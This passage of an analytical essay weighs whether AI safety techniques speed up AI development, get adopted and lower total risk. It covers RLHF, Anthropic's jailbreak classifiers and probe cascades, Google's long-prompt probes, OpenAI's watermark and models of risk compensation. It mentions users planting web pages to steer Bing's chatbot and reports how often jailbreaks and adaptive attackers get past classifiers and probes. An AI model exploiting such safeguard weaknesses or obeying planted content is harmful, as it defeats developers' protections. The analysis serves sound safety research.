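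Others in the discussion blamed poor training. Bing's chatbot repeated itself, but OpenAI's earlier supervised model and Google's LaMDA did not, even though neither had used RLHF. Bing could also search the web, and users were planting pages there to steer its behaviour. The episode is weak evidence for either side because the claim about Bing's training was a guess.

### Whether others would have built it anyway

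Christiano was sure that somebody would have developed RLHF eventually, and the early papers support this for the basic idea. Christiano and colleagues say that their method follows the same basic approach as work by Akrour and others from 2012 and 2014, and describe their own contribution as making it work at a much larger scale. Ziegler and colleagues mention that a separate group, Böhm and others, trained a summarising model on human judgments in the same year as their own work.

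It is much less clear who else would have turned the idea into a product. Habryka pointed out that no lab focused on capabilities had built its own RLHF system before ChatGPT, except Anthropic, which he set aside because many of its staff came from OpenAI. Christiano replied that John Schulman's team, which he believed had built ChatGPT, would have built such a system or something equally good without him. Habryka wasn't persuaded, because Schulman also cared about safety and worked at the same company. He wanted examples of RLHF teams at organisations that Christiano and his colleagues hadn't influenced.

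He also noticed that two defenses of RLHF work were hard to reconcile. People who worked on RLHF had told him that their work mattered because it might not otherwise happen, but the claim that it sped nothing up assumes that others would have done it anyway. Christiano's position was that doing it early let safety researchers start sooner on the next problem. That is consistent, but if RLHF arrived two years early, its commercial effects came two years early along with its safety benefits. The length of the head start affects the size of the total effect, but is little help in judging whether that effect is good or bad.

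### Whether earlier progress is bad

Christiano thought that speeding up AI a little might be good, because if developers had avoided RLHF, people would have underestimated language models for longer and then faced a more abrupt jump. He also expected most useful safety work to happen once systems were close to being dangerous, so he preferred to approach that point gradually, with large investments already made. He thought losing a week in 2018 did little harm, because few people were doing anything to reduce the risk then. Habryka worried more that a race between Google and Microsoft would bring in large companies that he considered less careful than the existing labs, and that they might make regulation harder. Someone else replied that big companies often welcome rules that their smaller competitors can't afford to follow.

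Part of this argument depends on how much safety research needs advanced models. Anthropic and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, both argued in 2023 that important safety work requires them. If so, faster AI progress also speeds up safety research. A 2026 analysis tested the claim on 521 AI safety papers and blog posts from 2019 to 2025, taken from three annual surveys of the field. A language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored each one on how much its central result depended on frontier models, the most capable ones available at the time.

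| Score | Meaning | Share of the 477 items scored |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | needed no experiments on AI models | 12.4% |
| 2 | older, smaller or specialised models were enough | 52.0% |
| 3 | stronger models helped, but weaker ones also showed the central result | 32.9% |
| 4 | needed a frontier model | 2.7% |

The most-cited quarter of the work depended more on frontier models, but only 7.3 per cent of it needed them. Dependence also varied widely by field, with most work on evaluations scoring 3 and all work on theory scoring 1 or 2. Research on AI control had the largest share that needed frontier models, at 8.9 per cent, which makes sense because a weak model isn't a realistic adversary for testing safeguards.

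The scores have had little checking. The analyst labelled ten items by hand, matching the model's score exactly on five and differing by one point on the other five. None of those disagreements involved a score of 4. Rewording the instructions to favour one view or the other made the share needing frontier models vary between 0 and 5 per cent. The data also leave out unpublished work inside the labs, where dependence on frontier models would be most likely.

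A bigger problem with using these figures to argue that safety research could do without progress in capabilities is that the scoring compares each paper with the best models of its own time. One paper that scored 2, for example, used Llama-2-7B-chat, a small chat model that was well behind the frontier in 2024 but would have been remarkable in 2019. The share of work scoring 1 or 2 also fell from 88 per cent before 2023 to 61 per cent in 2023, perhaps because capable chat models had become available to study. RLHF helped to create those models, and this should count among its benefits. The analysis does support the narrower conclusion that most published safety research could continue for some time on existing models.

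### A calculation for other techniques

The first two disagreements can go into a simple formula:

acceleration = size of the effect × share owed to the technique × time until someone else would have done it

The size of the effect is the percentage by which the product or method speeds up AI development. The share is the fraction of that speedup that would be lost if developers used the best available substitute. The time is how long another group would have taken to supply the technique. If the time is in days, the estimate is also in days.

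A reasonable middle case for RLHF and ChatGPT uses an effect of 3 per cent ($10 billion out of about $330 billion), a share of half and a time of one year. Half is roughly what the comparison with supervised training gives, and is the least that Habryka claimed. The one year is an assumption, because neither Habryka nor Christiano put a number on the time. The rest of the table changes one factor at a time, then all three together.

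| | Size of effect | Share | Time | Acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle case | 3% | 50% | 1 year | 5.5 days |
| Smaller effect | 2% | 50% | 1 year | 3.7 days |
| Larger effect | 15% | 50% | 1 year | 27 days |
| Good substitute | 3% | 10% | 1 year | 1.1 days |
| Poor substitute | 3% | 90% | 1 year | 9.9 days |
| Others close behind | 3% | 50% | 3 months | 1.4 days |
| Others far behind | 3% | 50% | 3 years | 16 days |
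| All low | 2% | 10% | 3 months | 4 hours |
| All high | 15% | 90% | 3 years | 148 days |

The larger effect of 15 per cent comes from multiplying Christiano's upper figure of 5 per cent by three, the low end of Habryka's multiplier. All these results depend on the assumption that 1 per cent more money makes progress 1 per cent faster, which probably overstates the effect of money.

The extremes of four hours and five months are unlikely because the factors aren't independent. A very valuable technique with no good substitute will attract other companies, which shortens the time until one of them builds it. But a lack of competitors can mean either that a technique isn't worth much or that nobody else has noticed its value yet. Habryka recalled, though he said he might be misremembering, that Christiano had once doubted RLHF could have such a large commercial effect because more capabilities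 researchers would otherwise have been working on it.

For a technique still in development, the easiest factor to investigate is often how long other groups would take to develop it independently. Researchers can look for similar papers from unconnected groups and ask whether those groups have the engineers and computing power to build the technique at scale. Withholding a result can delay the technique by at most that long, since others will eventually find it.

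The formula leaves out effects that last after others would have caught up. For example, if ChatGPT drew a company into the race that would otherwise have stayed out, that company kept competing after the head start ran out a year later. These effects need a separate estimate, which may well be larger than the one in the table.

### When a technique makes a product possible

Another way to detect capability spillover is to test whether a technique raises general capability. *Safetywashing* (2024) found that scores on many safety benchmarks correlate strongly with models' general capabilities and with the computation used to train them. The paper proposes defining safety research by goals that experiments can separate from general progress. Testing for general capability is a useful check on claims of safety, but it could easily have missed the spillover from RLHF. InstructGPT initially did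 worse than GPT-3 on several academic tests and still trailed on some after a fix, yet customers got much more use out of it. Researchers therefore also need to ask whether their technique enables something people would pay for.

Ben Garfinkel, who works on AI governance, gives the example of a house-cleaning robot. Getting it to clean as well as a person is largely an alignment problem, because it has to understand what the owner wants, including much that nobody would think to write down. Until someone solves that problem, nobody will want the robot in their home, however well it moves. Garfinkel finds this encouraging because it gives companies a strong commercial reason to work on alignment and stops them from selling the robot before they have made progress.

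In the formula, a technique like this would get a share close to 100 per cent of a very large effect, because there would be no product without it. The time would probably be short, since every robot company would be looking for the same thing. The profits would pay for more capable robots, and the technique might not be good enough for them. Anthropic's cheap safety classifiers could have a similar effect on a smaller scale.

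A safety technique can greatly speed up AI development even when it works exactly as its developers hoped. Whether the technique is worth having depends on how well it works on the systems that its profits pay for, and on whether people take more risks because they feel safer.

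## Predicting whether a developer will adopt a technique

A technique affects risk or the pace of AI development only once somebody uses it, and good published results are not enough to make a company adopt it. A classifier could catch every dangerous answer and still be useless to a developer if it doubled the cost of running the model or turned away one in ten harmless customers. To predict adoption, a researcher has to find out what drawbacks the technique has for the developer and how large they can be before the developer rejects it.

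### Frontiers and budgets

*Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model*, a 2026 essay from Redwood Research, which works on AI control, gives a simple model of this choice. Each combination of safeguards gives an AI system a certain level of safety and usefulness. Some combinations are wasteful because another would be safer and at least as useful. The rest form a frontier, along which a developer can gain safety only by giving up usefulness. The usefulness it gives up is the safety cost, and the most it is willing to give up is its safety budget, which determines the point it picks on the frontier.

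One of Redwood's measures of usefulness is how fast the developer makes progress, so a demanding safeguard might reduce usefulness as much as slowing all the developer's staff and computers by 20 per cent would.

A better technique moves the frontier outwards, so such a developer gets more safety for the same sacrifice. The developer can also move along the frontier by sacrificing more for safety. If it were willing to sacrifice enough, it would decline to train or release models whose risks it can't control.

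If the model is right, a developer ranks the available measures by how much safety each adds per unit of cost, then works down the list until the budget runs out. Suppose a company will accept a 5 per cent rise in running costs. It would reject a classifier that adds 24 per cent, however well it works. If the classifier's cost fell to 1 per cent, the company could adopt it and still have room for other measures. A large fall in cost can therefore do more for adoption than a further gain in accuracy. A technique also competes with every other safeguard for the same budget, so a developer may pass over a good technique because others add more safety for the same cost.

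Redwood Research describes two settings in which developers behave roughly like this. In one, the developer fully shares the safety researcher's aims and beliefs but has to hurry, perhaps because a competitor is a year behind and it would be disastrous for that competitor to catch up. The developer weighs the harm its own AI might do against the harm others might do if it slowed down, and evidence about which danger is larger helps it spend its budget better. Anything that makes this developer more capable also tends to raise its safety budget, because extra speed is worth less to a company that already has plenty, though the effect is weakened because advances soon spread to rivals. Better techniques help this developer, but urging it to spend more on safety does little, because by assumption it already spends what the researcher would.

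In the other setting, the developer cares less about the risk than the researcher does, but people who share the researcher's concerns can put pressure on it. The clearest example is staff who could threaten to resign. The company agrees to make changes up to some total cost, and the staff choose the ones that give the most safety for that cost. They can also check fairly easily whether the company keeps its word. The budget can grow if more valuable employees join in or if new evidence convinces the company that the risk is real.

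### When somebody else applies the pressure

The model stops working when the pressure comes from people who see the risks differently, such as regulators, the public or poorly informed staff. The developer then adopts whatever satisfies them at the lowest cost. A company criticized by its own employees will choose measures that calm them. If it faces outside assessors, it will work on the risks they can explain to their audience. Lawmakers have to choose measures in advance that outsiders can check, while companies lobby to change which ones are chosen.

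The model would apply again if a law capped the annual chance of an AI takeover, because companies would look for the most efficient way to stay under the cap. The essay argues that governments are unlikely to pass such a law, because companies will probably impose a risk of something like 10 or 20 per cent a year, and a government that believed this figure would do something much more drastic. The author would therefore doubt a company's official assessment if it came in below a legal limit. Those percentages are one researcher's expectation, but the argument also works with much lower ones.

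Under this kind of pressure, a technique's chances depend on how easily outsiders can understand it, whether they can verify that the company uses it, and which groups happen to like it. Cost still matters, but Redwood Research thinks it may explain less than half of what is politically feasible. Campaigning for specific measures may therefore be better than campaigning for a bigger safety budget in general. Redwood Research also favours techniques that still work when the company applying them isn't very sincere. Its example is AI control, because outsiders can test a control system more reliably than they can test whether a model is aligned.

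The essay contains no data, and its author expects both kinds of situation to occur. Two safeguards that developers adopted and one that a developer held back for years give some idea of how far the model applies.

### How Anthropic made its classifiers cheap

Safety classifiers are the best-documented case, because Anthropic has published figures on the drawbacks of two generations of them. Before the first generation, Sharma and colleagues built a prototype that withstood thousands of hours of attempted jailbreaks but refused about 44 per cent of the traffic on Claude's website, far too much for a commercial chatbot. They then expanded the list of permitted content, trained on more varied examples and reset the thresholds for blocking a message. The improved version covered the same dangerous subjects and refused about 1.7 per cent of traffic. It also stopped more of the jailbreaks recorded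 during the earlier testing, although nobody had designed those jailbreaks to beat it.

Sharma and colleagues set the thresholds much as if they had a safety budget. They first capped false alarms, for example allowing an increase of at most half a percentage point on one set of longer conversations, and then chose the thresholds that caught the most jailbreaks within those caps. Changing a threshold catches more jailbreaks only by accepting more false alarms, whereas the better classifier made it possible to catch more jailbreaks at the same rate of false alarms.

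The version that *Constitutional Classifiers* presented as practical covered only chemical weapons. It raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points and the compute needed to run the model by 23.7 per cent. In a follow-up, *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that these increases made the system less practical to deploy, and describe three changes to it.

They first replaced the separate classifiers for requests and answers with a single one that reads the whole exchange. This was more robust but used about 50 per cent more compute. Next they built a cascade, in which a small classifier reads everything and passes suspicious exchanges to a larger one. The small classifier can be overcautious because the exchanges it passes on aren't automatically refused. Finally, they replaced the small classifier with an activation probe, which reuses numbers the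 main model has already computed.

| System | Running cost (first generation = 100) | Refusals per million exchanges in production | Serious vulnerabilities per million test queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| First generation | 100 | 730 | 19 |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 380 | 9 |
| Cascade of two classifiers | 27.8 | 360 | 9 |
| Cascade with a probe | 3.5 | 500 | 5 |

The final system costs about a fortieth as much to run as the exchange classifier. If the first generation added 23.7 per cent to running costs, the exchange classifier would add about 35.6 per cent, and the final system roughly 0.9 per cent. This is close to Anthropic's figure of roughly 1 per cent for traffic to Claude Opus 4, but the calculation is rough because the guarded models differ. The 23.7 per cent was for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while the final system guards Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the same classifier adds a smaller percentage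 to the cost of a more expensive model.

The improvement in refusals is less certain. Anthropic reports an 87 per cent drop, from 3,800 extra refusals per million conversations (an increase of 0.38 percentage points) to 500 refusals per million exchanges (a rate of 0.05 per cent). But the higher figure comes from a sample of 5,000 conversations, so it represents about 19 extra refusals. In the follow-up's own comparison, the first generation refused 730 exchanges per million, so the drop was about a third. The cascade of two classifiers refused even fewer. Anthropic chose to add the probe, which cut the running cost to an eighth but, if the traffic was similar, led to about 140 more refusals per million.

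Most of that last saving came from no longer running a separate classifier on everything. In the cascade of two classifiers, the small one accounted for about 77 per cent of the cost and passed roughly 10 per cent of traffic to the larger one. Replacing the small classifier with a probe removes almost all of that 77 per cent. The probe also passes on only about 5.5 per cent of traffic, which nearly halves the cost of the larger classifier. That leaves about 13 per cent of the cascade's cost (0.23 × 0.55), which matches the eightfold saving in the table. Before the probe was introduced, ordinary engineering work on the larger classifier and the software around it had already cut costs by a factor of three.

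Cunningham and colleagues use Gemma 3, an open model from Google, to illustrate how little computation a probe needs. A probe that reads every layer of the 27-billion-parameter version needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier the size of the 4-billion-parameter version would need about 8 billion, some 21,000 times as many.

The probe also has to work while users watch the answer appear, so it must judge an answer before the model has finished it. This makes training awkward. Each training example has a single label for the whole exchange, but a harmful answer may start harmlessly. If training pushed the probe to predict the label at every token, it would learn to treat innocent openings as suspicious. Cunningham and colleagues average the probe's scores over 16 tokens, so that one odd word can't set it off. They then weight the training penalty at each token *t* by

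w_t = exp(z_t) / Σ_s exp(z_s)

where z_t is the averaged score at that token and the sum runs over all the tokens scored in the exchange. A token with a low score gets almost no weight, so training hardly penalises the probe for rating a harmless opening as harmless. A confident false alarm gets a large weight and therefore a large penalty.

When the probe passes an exchange to the larger classifier, the system adds 0.55 times the probe's score to 0.45 times the classifier's and refuses if the total is too high. The two work better together because they tend to make different mistakes. On its own, the probe flagged more harmless scientific questions. Out of a million exchanges, about 55,000 reach the larger classifier and about 500 end in a refusal.

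The final system also had the best security record of the four, but the evidence for this is much weaker than the evidence for the savings. Testers found one serious vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts. At the first generation's rate, we would expect them to find three or four, but they would still find one or fewer by chance about one time in nine.

### Why Google had to redesign its probes

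Google DeepMind wanted to use probes to catch requests for help with cyberattacks, and the main obstacle was accuracy rather than cost. Kramár and colleagues found that probe designs from earlier research missed nearly all harmful requests when the prompt was very long. The simplest probes average over the whole prompt, so a harmful passage of a few dozen tokens barely changes the score of a prompt with several hundred thousand. Academic tests had rarely exposed this problem, which matters in practice because people paste whole code repositories into Gemini.

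Taking the highest-scoring tokens instead of an average creates the opposite problem, because a long harmless prompt has many more tokens that might score high by accident. Kramár and colleagues selected a compromise that calculates a weighted average within each window of ten tokens and uses the highest of these averages as the prompt's score.

| Probe design | Attacks missed in long prompts | Harmless long prompts flagged |
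|---|---|---|
| Average over all tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Weighted average (attention probe) | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Highest-scoring tokens | 0.4% | 7.8% |
| Highest ten-token window (selected) | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Weighted average, trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% |

Training on long prompts also solved the problem, but it cost 22 times as much, because the activations for prompts of up to a million tokens don't fit in the chips' memory. Kramár and colleagues preferred a design they could train on 3,175 examples, none of them long prompts, because the training process was much simpler. Its overall error was slightly higher (2.64 per cent against 2.38), so a researcher who reported only accuracy would have recommended the other probe.

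These overall error rates are weighted averages, and the weights suggest how much false alarms matter to a developer. False alarms on ordinary traffic counted ten times as much as missed attacks, so reducing them by 0.1 percentage points was worth as much as catching another 1 per cent of attacks. Kramár and colleagues explain that attacks are very rare, so almost everyone affected by an oversensitive filter has a legitimate request. They gave false alarms on security questions that closely resemble attacks less than half the weight of missed attacks.

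Google's probes can also be used in a cascade, where the probe classifies the clear cases and the uncertain ones go to Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model prompted to act as a classifier. One version of this cascade made fewer errors than Flash alone at about one-fiftieth of the running cost, although the margins of error are wide.

The work informed the probes that Google now uses in production, although Kramár and colleagues openly state that the new designs do little to stop adaptive attackers, who study a defence and adjust to it. This is a serious weakness, and there may be no complete solution. On one set of automatically generated jailbreaks, the selected probe missed 42 per cent of attacks and Flash missed 21 per cent. Google evidently thought that a safeguard that takes little compute and works against less determined attackers was still worth having, so a technique doesn't have to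 solve the whole problem before a developer adopts it.

### The watermark that OpenAI held back

A text watermark is a hidden statistical pattern in a model's choice of words. Software with the right key can detect it, which could help teachers spot essays written by a chatbot or researchers trace propaganda. OpenAI had a watermark ready for about a year before the *Wall Street Journal* revealed it in August 2024, and staff had been arguing about it for roughly two years (The Decoder, 2024). Language Log's *Watermarking AI output, again* quotes an insider saying that releasing it was "just a matter of pressing a button".

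OpenAI's watermark was 99.9 per cent effective, according to internal company documents reported by Search Engine Journal, though outsiders couldn't check that figure. Its running cost should also be low, because it doesn't need a second model to process every exchange.

OpenAI and the press gave several reasons for holding it back:

- Almost 30 per cent of ChatGPT users in a company survey said that they would use the service less if it had a watermark. Another survey for OpenAI found that people worldwide supported detection tools by four to one.
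- In figures that Digital Trends reports, 69 per cent of users expected a detector to be unreliable and to lead to false accusations of cheating. OpenAI had already withdrawn an earlier detector, which recognised only 26 per cent of AI-written text and wrongly flagged 9 per cent of human writing.
- People could remove the watermark by translating the text or having another model reword it.
- OpenAI thought that it might hurt people who aren't native English speakers and use ChatGPT as a writing aid, according to Economy Middle East.

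Ease of removal can't be the whole explanation, since Google released its probes knowing that determined attackers could get past them. False alarms probably matter more here, because they do more harm. If the remaining 0.1 per cent were all false accusations, a million honest essays would produce 1,000 of them. That isn't far from the 500 refusals per million of Anthropic's classifiers, but a student could lose a degree over a false accusation, while a refusal only briefly annoys a user.

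Another difference suggested by the survey results is that a watermark mostly benefits teachers, publishers and readers, while the people who pay for ChatGPT may prefer that nobody can tell they used it. In Redwood's terms, the safety cost was lost customers, and four-to-one support among the general public did not reduce it. The 30 per cent figure probably overstates the loss, since people often threaten to leave a service and then stay, but watermarking was still a large risk for a company whose competitors weren't doing it.

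The European Union's AI Act then added legal pressure by requiring providers to mark generated text in a form that machines can detect. The duty began on 2 August 2026, with a grace period until 2 December for systems already on the market, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026). OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* (2026), published on 5 October, announces a text watermark in response to the Act, which ChatGPT users in the EU will get over the following weeks. Elsewhere, developers who use OpenAI's API can switch the watermark on for some models, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI is adding watermarks to ChatGPT text in the EU*.

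OpenAI has made the detector available only to approved researchers and expert organisations for now, so a teacher in Paris can't use it to check an essay. The company's reason is that the detector is unreliable. Business Today's *OpenAI plans to watermark ChatGPT and Codex text output in EU* (2026) reports that in OpenAI's own tests, replacing 10 per cent of the words with synonyms cut detection from around 92 per cent to 66 per cent. That is a sensible reason for caution, but we would also expect this outcome from Redwood's argument, because OpenAI is supplying what the law requires, where the law requires it.

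The same law had a wider effect on Anthropic. After signing the EU's code of practice, the company began marking Claude's output for users worldwide, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic starts marking all of Claude’s output worldwide* (2026). Outside pressure can therefore lead developers to adopt a technique without determining how widely each one applies it.

### A checklist for predicting adoption

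The three cases suggest five things to find out about a technique.

| | Anthropic's classifiers | Google's probes | OpenAI's watermark before 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running cost | fell from 23.7% to roughly 1% | almost nothing for the probe alone | probably low |
| False refusals or alarms | about 500 refusals per million exchanges | ten times the weight of missed attacks | fear of false accusations |
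| Fit with existing infrastructure | works while the answer appears | needs no training on long prompts | ready to release |
| Internal owner | infrastructure and monitoring staff among the authors | a separate team put it into production | a divided company |
| Outside pressure | Anthropic's own published policy | similar safeguards at other developers | public support, but no legal duty |

Researchers should state a technique's running cost as a percentage of the cost of running the model it protects, which the developer already pays. They should measure false refusals on real traffic. Anthropic did this for a month in a shadow deployment, in which its final system scored real traffic alongside the live one. Outside researchers rarely have that option, but they can use a public collection of ordinary conversations, as Sharma and colleagues did when setting thresholds. A false refusal rate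 that looks small in a paper can still be too high. For example, a rate of one in a thousand would mean a thousand wrongly refused requests for every million harmless ones.

Researchers outside a company can easily overlook whether a technique fits its existing infrastructure. A safeguard that needs the complete answer would work badly in a chatbot that shows its answers word by word. A probe is trained on one model's activations, so a developer has to train a new one when it changes the model, and an outside vendor can't attach a probe to a closed model at all. Performance on long prompts is also worth testing early, because the older probes did so badly on them.

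The papers' credits indicate how much work an internal owner has to organise. Anthropic's follow-up has 29 authors, 15 of whom worked on infrastructure or monitoring. Google's paper has seven authors, and its acknowledgements name another 15 people who helped put probes into production. Without a team like that inside the company, a technique can go undeployed indefinitely, even if everyone there agrees that it works.

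The effect of outside pressure depends on who applies it and what would satisfy them. The pressure on Anthropic came partly from its own published commitments, so the people judging its classifiers cared whether the classifiers stopped jailbreaks. If a regulator can check only whether a mark is present, developers will add marks whether or not they work.

Three cases can't show how much weight each item deserves. Both successes come from the developers' own papers, and companies seldom publish work on safeguards they tried and quietly dropped. The watermark does suggest that paying customers' objections can outweigh low cost and technical readiness, at least until a law applies to competitors too.

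The checklist can still distinguish between techniques that look equally good on paper. Filtering dangerous biology out of training data, as O'Brien and colleagues did, takes little computation and adds nothing to the cost of running the model. It doesn't annoy customers with refusals, although the model may do worse on legitimate questions about the filtered subject. The main obstacle is timing, because a developer can adopt the filter only when it trains a new model from scratch. The team in charge of pre-training data would also have to agree to the filter before that run begins, and outsiders could check it afterwards only by seeing the data or testing what the model knows. A developer planning a training run for next month is therefore much more likely to adopt the filter than one that has just finished a run, even if both have the same safety budget.

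## Checking whether adoption lowers total risk

A developer that adopts a safety technique may then release a more capable model, or offer the same model to more people, because doing so has become less dangerous. This is called risk compensation, and it can cancel some or all of the technique's benefit. Adoption lowers total risk only if the technique removes more risk than the developer then adds.

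### How competition can use up a safety gain

Robert Trager, Paolo Bova, Nicholas Emery-Xu, Eoghan Stafford and Allan Dafoe set out the safety-performance tradeoff model in a 2022 working paper. Modeling Cooperation, a group that built an interactive version with Trager, introduces the model with a puzzle. Suppose researchers discover how to align many AI systems with little loss of performance, and every company and government learns the method. How could the systems that companies deploy a few years later be just as risky as before?

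In the model, each company chooses a combination of safety and performance. A company that accepts more risk can expect a more capable system if no disaster occurs, much as an investor can expect higher returns from riskier shares. Redwood Research's model includes a similar trade-off but helps to predict which safeguards a developer will choose, while this one concerns the risk that remains after that choice.

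The discovery makes every level of performance safer, so risk would fall if companies kept building the same systems. But each company can now get ahead of its rivals by building something more capable at a risk it already tolerated. The rivals respond in the same way, and together the companies can cancel the whole reduction in risk.

Companies can trade extra safety for performance only up to a limit, which Modeling Cooperation calls the performance boundary. Beyond it, more performance is prohibitively expensive however much risk a company accepts. For companies already at the boundary, any further safety improvement therefore reduces risk. A company below the boundary may use all of a small improvement to increase performance, but a large improvement takes the company to the boundary with some of the added safety left over.

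Even a small improvement therefore helps at companies that care little about safety, because they are already at the boundary. But it may encourage more careful companies to stop holding back. Careless companies are still not preferable, because their systems are riskier to begin with.

The model leaves out techniques that move the boundary itself, as RLHF plausibly did when it made chatbots more useful. Modeling Cooperation expects some risk compensation in such cases too, though probably less than among companies far below the boundary.

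### A worked example

The following example is an invented illustration, and its numbers don't estimate anything about real developers. A single developer chooses a level of performance, p, up to a boundary of 2. The probability of disaster is cp, so c is the danger of each unit of performance, and a better safety technique lowers c. The developer earns p if there is no disaster. If there is one, it earns nothing and also loses D, which covers only the losses that the developer itself bears. Its expected payoff is

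p(1 − cp) − Dcp

Below the boundary, the payoff is highest at p = (1 − Dc)/(2c). Multiplying this by c gives the risk that the developer chooses, (1 − Dc)/2.

| Developer's own loss (D) | Danger per unit (c) | Performance chosen (p) | Risk of disaster | Risk if performance had not changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 0.25 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0.1 | 2 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
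| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 1.5 | 0.375 | 0.125 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 2 | 0.2 | 0.05 |

A developer with D = 0 stands to lose only the income from its product. When a technique halves the danger, the developer doubles performance, so risk stays at 0.5. The developer reaches the boundary at c = 0.25, and only improvements beyond that point lower the risk.

With D = 1 the developer is more cautious, and its risk starts lower, at 0.25. When the technique halves the danger, the developer triples its performance and risk rises to 0.375. The developer had attempted little while each unit of performance was very dangerous because it stood to lose D, and that loss matters less once there is more to gain. Risk peaks at 0.4 when c reaches 0.2 and the boundary begins to bind. It falls below 0.25 only when c is less than 0.125, so the technique has to remove more than three quarters of the danger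 before anyone outside the company is safer.

The developer is acting in its own interest, since its expected payoff rises from 0.125 to about 0.56 when c falls from 0.5 to 0.25. But other people bear part of the risk. If they would lose more than 3.5 units in a disaster, their extra expected loss is larger than the developer's gain, not counting what customers get from the better product.

The result is much worse if the technique doesn't work. Suppose the developer believes that c has fallen to 0.25 when it is still 0.5. It chooses p = 1.5, so the real risk is 0.75, three times what it was before. Adopting a technique in name only can therefore do more harm than not adopting it, if the developer believes its own claims.

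The biggest omission is competition. To add it, suppose two identical developers compete for a prize worth 1. Each wins with a probability equal to its share of their combined performance, but a winner whose system causes a disaster gets nothing. Each also loses D if its own system causes a disaster, whether or not it wins. Below the boundary, both choose a risk of 1/(3 + 4D), which doesn't depend on c. With D = 1, this is about 14 per cent each, whether c is 0.5 or 0.25. Halving c makes both double their performance, so neither gets any closer to winning. They reach the boundary only when c drops below about 0.07. The 14 per cent isn't comparable with the risks in the table, because the prize is fixed here. But the safety gain is fully offset by higher performance, which is the same effect that Trager and colleagues describe.

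The example also leaves out the period between the adoption of a technique and the arrival of a more capable model, when risk is lower. It doesn't account for the developer's own safety work either, which might shrink when outsiders do more of it.

### Whether total risk can rise

In Trager and colleagues' model, a safety improvement can also raise total risk, but only if the improvement works at every level of performance and a particular formula determines who wins the race. Modeling Cooperation calls both assumptions "quite restrictive" and thinks the result is highly unlikely in practice.

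The single-developer example needs no formula for winning, but it still relies on the other assumption, that a lower c makes every level of performance safer in proportion. Suppose instead that the technique halves the danger only up to p = 0.5 and does nothing above that. The cautious developer then stays at 0.5, and risk falls from 0.25 to 0.125. Many real techniques are probably closer to this second case. For example, a classifier that protects today's model against known attacks may not make a much more capable successor safe enough to release.

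The essay *notes on risk compensation* is less reassuring. It uses a different formula for the probability of disaster and gets the same pattern as the table. The essay argues that more than full compensation is typical when the developer would rather have no product than a disaster, and when safety concerns are keeping performance far below what the developer would otherwise choose. Its example is aeroplanes. If they still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' first prototype, hardly anyone would fly and there would be fewer crashes. Early improvements therefore increased the number of accidents by making flying worthwhile. Later ones made each flight much safer, and airlines had little to gain by flying more recklessly in return. Guest and colleagues call the same concern about AI "the dangerous valley problem".

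A commenter on the essay doubted that AI developers were holding back enough for risk compensation to matter yet. The author largely agreed, but expected it to matter more once systems offered enormous benefits and large risks. The commenter also pointed out that much technical safety work helps developers learn how dangerous their systems are. That makes it less likely that one unusually optimistic company presses ahead while the rest hold back, so the work could be valuable even where risk compensation is strong.

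### Whether careful developers fall behind

So far every developer has adopted the technique. A different argument starts from uneven adoption:

1. Developers with more capable AI improve it faster, because they attract more investment and can use their own models for research.
2. Careful developers progress more slowly than careless ones, because safeguards take computing power and failed safety tests take time to fix.
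3. Careless developers are more likely to cause a disaster.
4. Without regulation, careful developers adopt new safeguards and careless ones don't.

Each new safeguard therefore puts careful developers further behind, and a careless one ends up with the most capable AI. On this view, strong safety research with weak regulation could be worse than having little of either.

The first premise is plausible, but leads can be short because discoveries spread. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models the limiting case in which every company publishes its findings immediately. No company can then get ahead, and they all slow to the pace they would have chosen together. Real companies keep much of their research private, so a lead can still grow.

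The second premise depends on how much the safeguard slows a company down. In the baseline of Gan's model, developers use half of their computing power for capability research and take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Moving one percentage point of computing power out of research delays the more advanced AI by 0.11 months, or a little over three days. Moving half of the research share delays it by about four months. Anthropic's latest classifiers take so little computing power that a company is unlikely to lose a race because of them, but a much more demanding safeguard could make it lose. These delays come from an illustrative calibration, and they don't count staff time, failed tests or contracts that a careful company turns down.

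Some techniques help the company that adopts them. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, note that the safety cost can be small or nonexistent where only safe systems do well in the market, as with self-driving cars. Even there, a company faces a tradeoff in deciding whether to let the car drive itself on city streets as well as motorways. *Six Thoughts on AI Safety* similarly argues that AI agents will need to be safe to be useful, but warns that markets may adapt more slowly than the technology advances. Where customers reward safety, careful developers gain an advantage and the second premise fails.

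The third premise is nearly true by definition if both developers have equally capable systems. It is less clear when one is far ahead, since a careless company with a weak model may do less damage than a careful one with a very powerful model. Jensen and colleagues studied what happens when somebody subsidises the computing power of a careful developer, which they define as one that believes safety is expensive to achieve. Subsidising a much more careful developer usually made a disaster less likely, but subsidising a slightly more careful one often made it more likely. A small subsidy can go largely into performance, which makes safety harder to achieve, while a big enough one puts the developer so far ahead that it can concentrate on safety. If this is right, setting a slightly more careful company back a little may not do much harm, although Jensen and colleagues didn't test that case.

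The fourth premise holds best for expensive techniques whose benefits go to people other than the customer, such as OpenAI's watermark. RLHF was the opposite, and it spread through the industry without any law requiring it. A technique that is cheap or improves the product will reach careless developers too. Uneven adoption is then no longer the problem, but risk compensation may be, because these same techniques make a more ambitious release attractive.

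The argument also depends on careless developers keeping up their speed. In Gan's model, when one company slows to the pace that would be best for all companies together, its rivals also slow, but only part of the way to that pace. Risk across the industry falls, but by much less than if the same limit applied to everyone. The rivals' response depends on how the model divides the prize, and Gan warns that rivals may not slow down when one company does.

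### Rules that cover only part of the problem

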